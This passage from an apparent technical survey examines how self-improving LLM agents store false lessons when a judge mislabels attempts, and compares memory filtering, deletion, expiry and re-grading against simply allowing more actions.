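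Based on their counts, Gemini 3 Flash labeled about 53% of all attempts on the shopping site correctly, little better than chance, and GPT-5.4-mini about 67%. Both figures are below the range in which Ouyang and colleagues found that accuracy made little difference.

Hajimiri and colleagues attribute the judge's errors to its limited evidence. It receives the agent's reasoning and final reply, and sometimes the last page the agent visited, but not the pages in between. If an agent reports a total from an order history after reading only the first page, the judge can't detect the omission. A stronger judge with the same evidence would have the same problem. Giving the judge every page could take hundreds of thousands of tokens per attempt.

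### One false lesson in ten later tasks

Suppose an agent working on the café problem counts only the afternoon's sales, and the judge wrongly labels the attempt a success because the arithmetic is correct. The software then stores the lesson "To find sales revenue, multiply the last quantity by the price" and retrieves it for ten later sales problems.

Suppose reading this mistake lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points, in a debate or in a later task. In a two-round debate, the wrong answer affects one question, so the expected loss is 0.2 right answers. The stored lesson affects ten tasks, so the expected loss is 2 successful tasks.

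The loss grows if the false lesson leads to new ones. If the software retrieves each false lesson ten times, and each task that uses one has a 5% chance of producing another lesson with the same mistake, then each false lesson produces half a new one on average. The expected total loss is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4. At a 10% chance, each false lesson produces one new one on average, and the expected total loss grows without limit.

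True lessons also help each time the software retrieves them, so repeated use alone doesn't justify a stricter filter. But an agent can often relearn a true lesson that the judge wrongly rejected. Suppose a true lesson raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points in each of ten tasks. If the agent relearns it after the next similar task, rejecting it loses only 0.1 right answers on average, compared with 2 for accepting the false lesson. Treating NOT SURE as NO therefore makes more sense for memory than for debate, unless the judge keeps rejecting the same true lesson.

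An agent may follow a false memory even when it can work out the right answer. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), a memory wrongly links the word "Tuesday" with doubling. The agent recognizes that the answer to a new problem is 61, but doubles it anyway and answers 122. In another example, the agent is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so filtering by confidence or perplexity would not catch such mistakes.

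### Self-judged labels against true ones

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared a model's judgments directly with true labels. They tested agents on writing code to query hospital records, planning a car's path, and identifying network attacks. Each agent began with 100 to 180 stored examples and then either kept that memory fixed or added its own attempts.

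| Attempts added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that were truly good | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Filtering with a model's judgments worked better than storing everything in all three tasks, but filtering with true labels worked better still. In the driving task, adding self-judged attempts gave worse results than adding none. These agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the differences may not be the same size with current models.

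A judge's mistakes do more damage if the system also uses the judge's scores to choose what to retrieve. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) analyze a system that retrieves each memory with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the memory's score and a smaller $T$ means a stronger preference for high scores. Suppose the system holds nine correct memories with a score of 1 and one wrong memory, and $T$ is 0.5. The system retrieves the wrong memory 1.5% of the time if it is correctly scored 0, but 10% of the time, almost seven times as often, if the agent graded it 1.

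Retrieving by similarity alone avoids this problem, but the agent may still see the score next to the memory and trust the memory more because of it. In a test of writing database queries, an agent with no memory was right 52.4% of the time, and one with self-graded memory was right 54.0% of the time. Lowering inflated scores with a separate signal, without access to the right answers, raised accuracy to 56.9%.

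### When a correct grade leads to a false lesson

Even with perfect grading, some lessons would still be false. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, gave ReasoningBank the true outcome of every attempt. With WebArena tasks in their usual order, which begins with easier ones, memory raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 1.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. When they shuffled the tasks, memory lowered it by 4.5 points.

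Some of the stored lessons recommended sending requests directly to a website's programming interface, although the agent could only use a browser. The model writing the lessons didn't know about that restriction. Clearer descriptions of the environment, together with grading criteria and feedback, recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

An attempt can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Hippo* (2026) reports 412 WebArena attempts that counted as successes but were considered lucky by a judge. In 193 of them, the reference answer included "N/A", and in 192 of those the agent had given no final reply. Storing such attempts as good examples could teach an agent to give up.

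Even an accurate account of a failure can produce a bad rule. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an agent that had to go back before starting a new search. It turned this lesson into a rule to always go back from a results page. Another agent used up its allowed steps on an exhaustive search, then recorded the search as a successful strategy.

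*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how an unlucky failure affected later tool choices in 11 current models. Each invented task offered two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80% to 93% and the other with 50% to 70%. In a scripted attempt, the better tool failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson about it. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson along with the full record of both tools. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

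The label "failure" was correct here, so a better judge wouldn't have prevented the mistake. Changing the prompt that asks for the lesson did help. Telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5%. Using the same prompt after successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needs to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, and small or absent in the five from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was also much weaker when the record included a statement that failures were independent of one another. Without that statement, a model could reasonably infer from a recent failure that the tool had broken.

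### Deletion, expiry and re-grading

Removing a false lesson can undo its harm. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that build towers from blocks in a simulated world. One agent had noted that placing blocks didn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this lesson, the agent built significantly taller towers. But they already knew which note was false, and identifying false notes is the hard part in practice.

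False memories can be found by tracking what happens when an agent uses them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues delete a memory if the agent has retrieved it more than a set number of times and the average result of those tasks is too low. With true labels, this raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.3 points. A model used as the judge can delete good memories as well as accept bad ones. With a model's judgments, deletion raised accuracy by 0.7 points on hospital records but lowered it by 3.0 on driving and 7.6 on network attacks.

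This approach also has to let some harm happen first. If the software waits for five uses, the false café lesson has already caused half of its direct damage. It is also hard to tell which lesson caused a failure. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a system that adds five lessons to each task and counts how often each one precedes a success or a failure. If one false lesson causes a failure, the system also counts that failure against the other four. It can distinguish the false lesson from the others only after many tasks with different combinations of lessons.

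Deleting a lesson doesn't delete the attempts the agent made while following it, and the same error can reappear when a model draws new lessons from them. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the attempts and their outcomes but discard each lesson after one task. For each new task, the system either shows the agent similar attempts or writes a new lesson from them. This method averaged 59.9% across three models and three sets of tasks, compared with 53.5% for keeping only attempts, 49.0% for keeping only lessons and 49.3% for keeping both. False lessons may not explain the whole difference, because lessons can also leave out useful details.

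**Expiry.** Software can also remove memories that it hasn't retrieved for a while. In the hospital task, with true labels, this cut the number of stored attempts from 1,012 to 302 with no loss of accuracy. But it doesn't remove false lessons that are retrieved often, which are the most harmful kind.

A memory can also become wrong when the world changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models after changes that made their earlier experience out of date. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded 46% of the time. Agents given a history written by the researchers succeeded 58% of the time, but this rose to 88% when the history showed the agent reading back its saved result to confirm it, a habit the agents copied. Storing a check with a procedure may protect an agent better than an expiry date, since nobody has to guess when the procedure will stop working.

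Revising old memories may work better than only adding new ones. After 400 tasks, the full version of *Hippo*, which updates its memory, solved 82% of 50 unseen tasks, compared with 66% for a version that could only add new memories.

**Re-grading.** A second grade helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Asadolahi and colleagues prove this for their model of memory scores. In their tests, re-grading with stronger models, models from other families or panels of judges didn't make the mistakes independent enough. They suggest using a different kind of evidence, such as running a query or looking up a source. These checks take more resources than grading, but an agent runs the check once and can benefit every time it retrieves the memory.

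### Memory against a longer attempt

As with debate, the fair comparison is with a simpler method that uses a similar amount of compute. Hajimiri and colleagues tested agents without memory but allowed them 15 actions per task instead of 10. They also removed duplicate text from the web pages these agents read. The table gives the average success rate on four WebArena sites and the number of tokens per task, in thousands.

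| Model | ReasoningBank | No memory, more actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3%, 82.6 | 44.8%, 73.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6%, 81.0 | 32.7%, 90.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 37.0%, 101.9 | 42.1%, 95.5 |

The agents without memory did better with all three models and used fewer tokens with two of them. On a set of office tasks with Qwen3.6-27B, both methods succeeded 55.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues got their gains with older models, which had more to learn from stored advice. With these newer models, a few extra actions usually helped more than stored lessons the model had judged itself.
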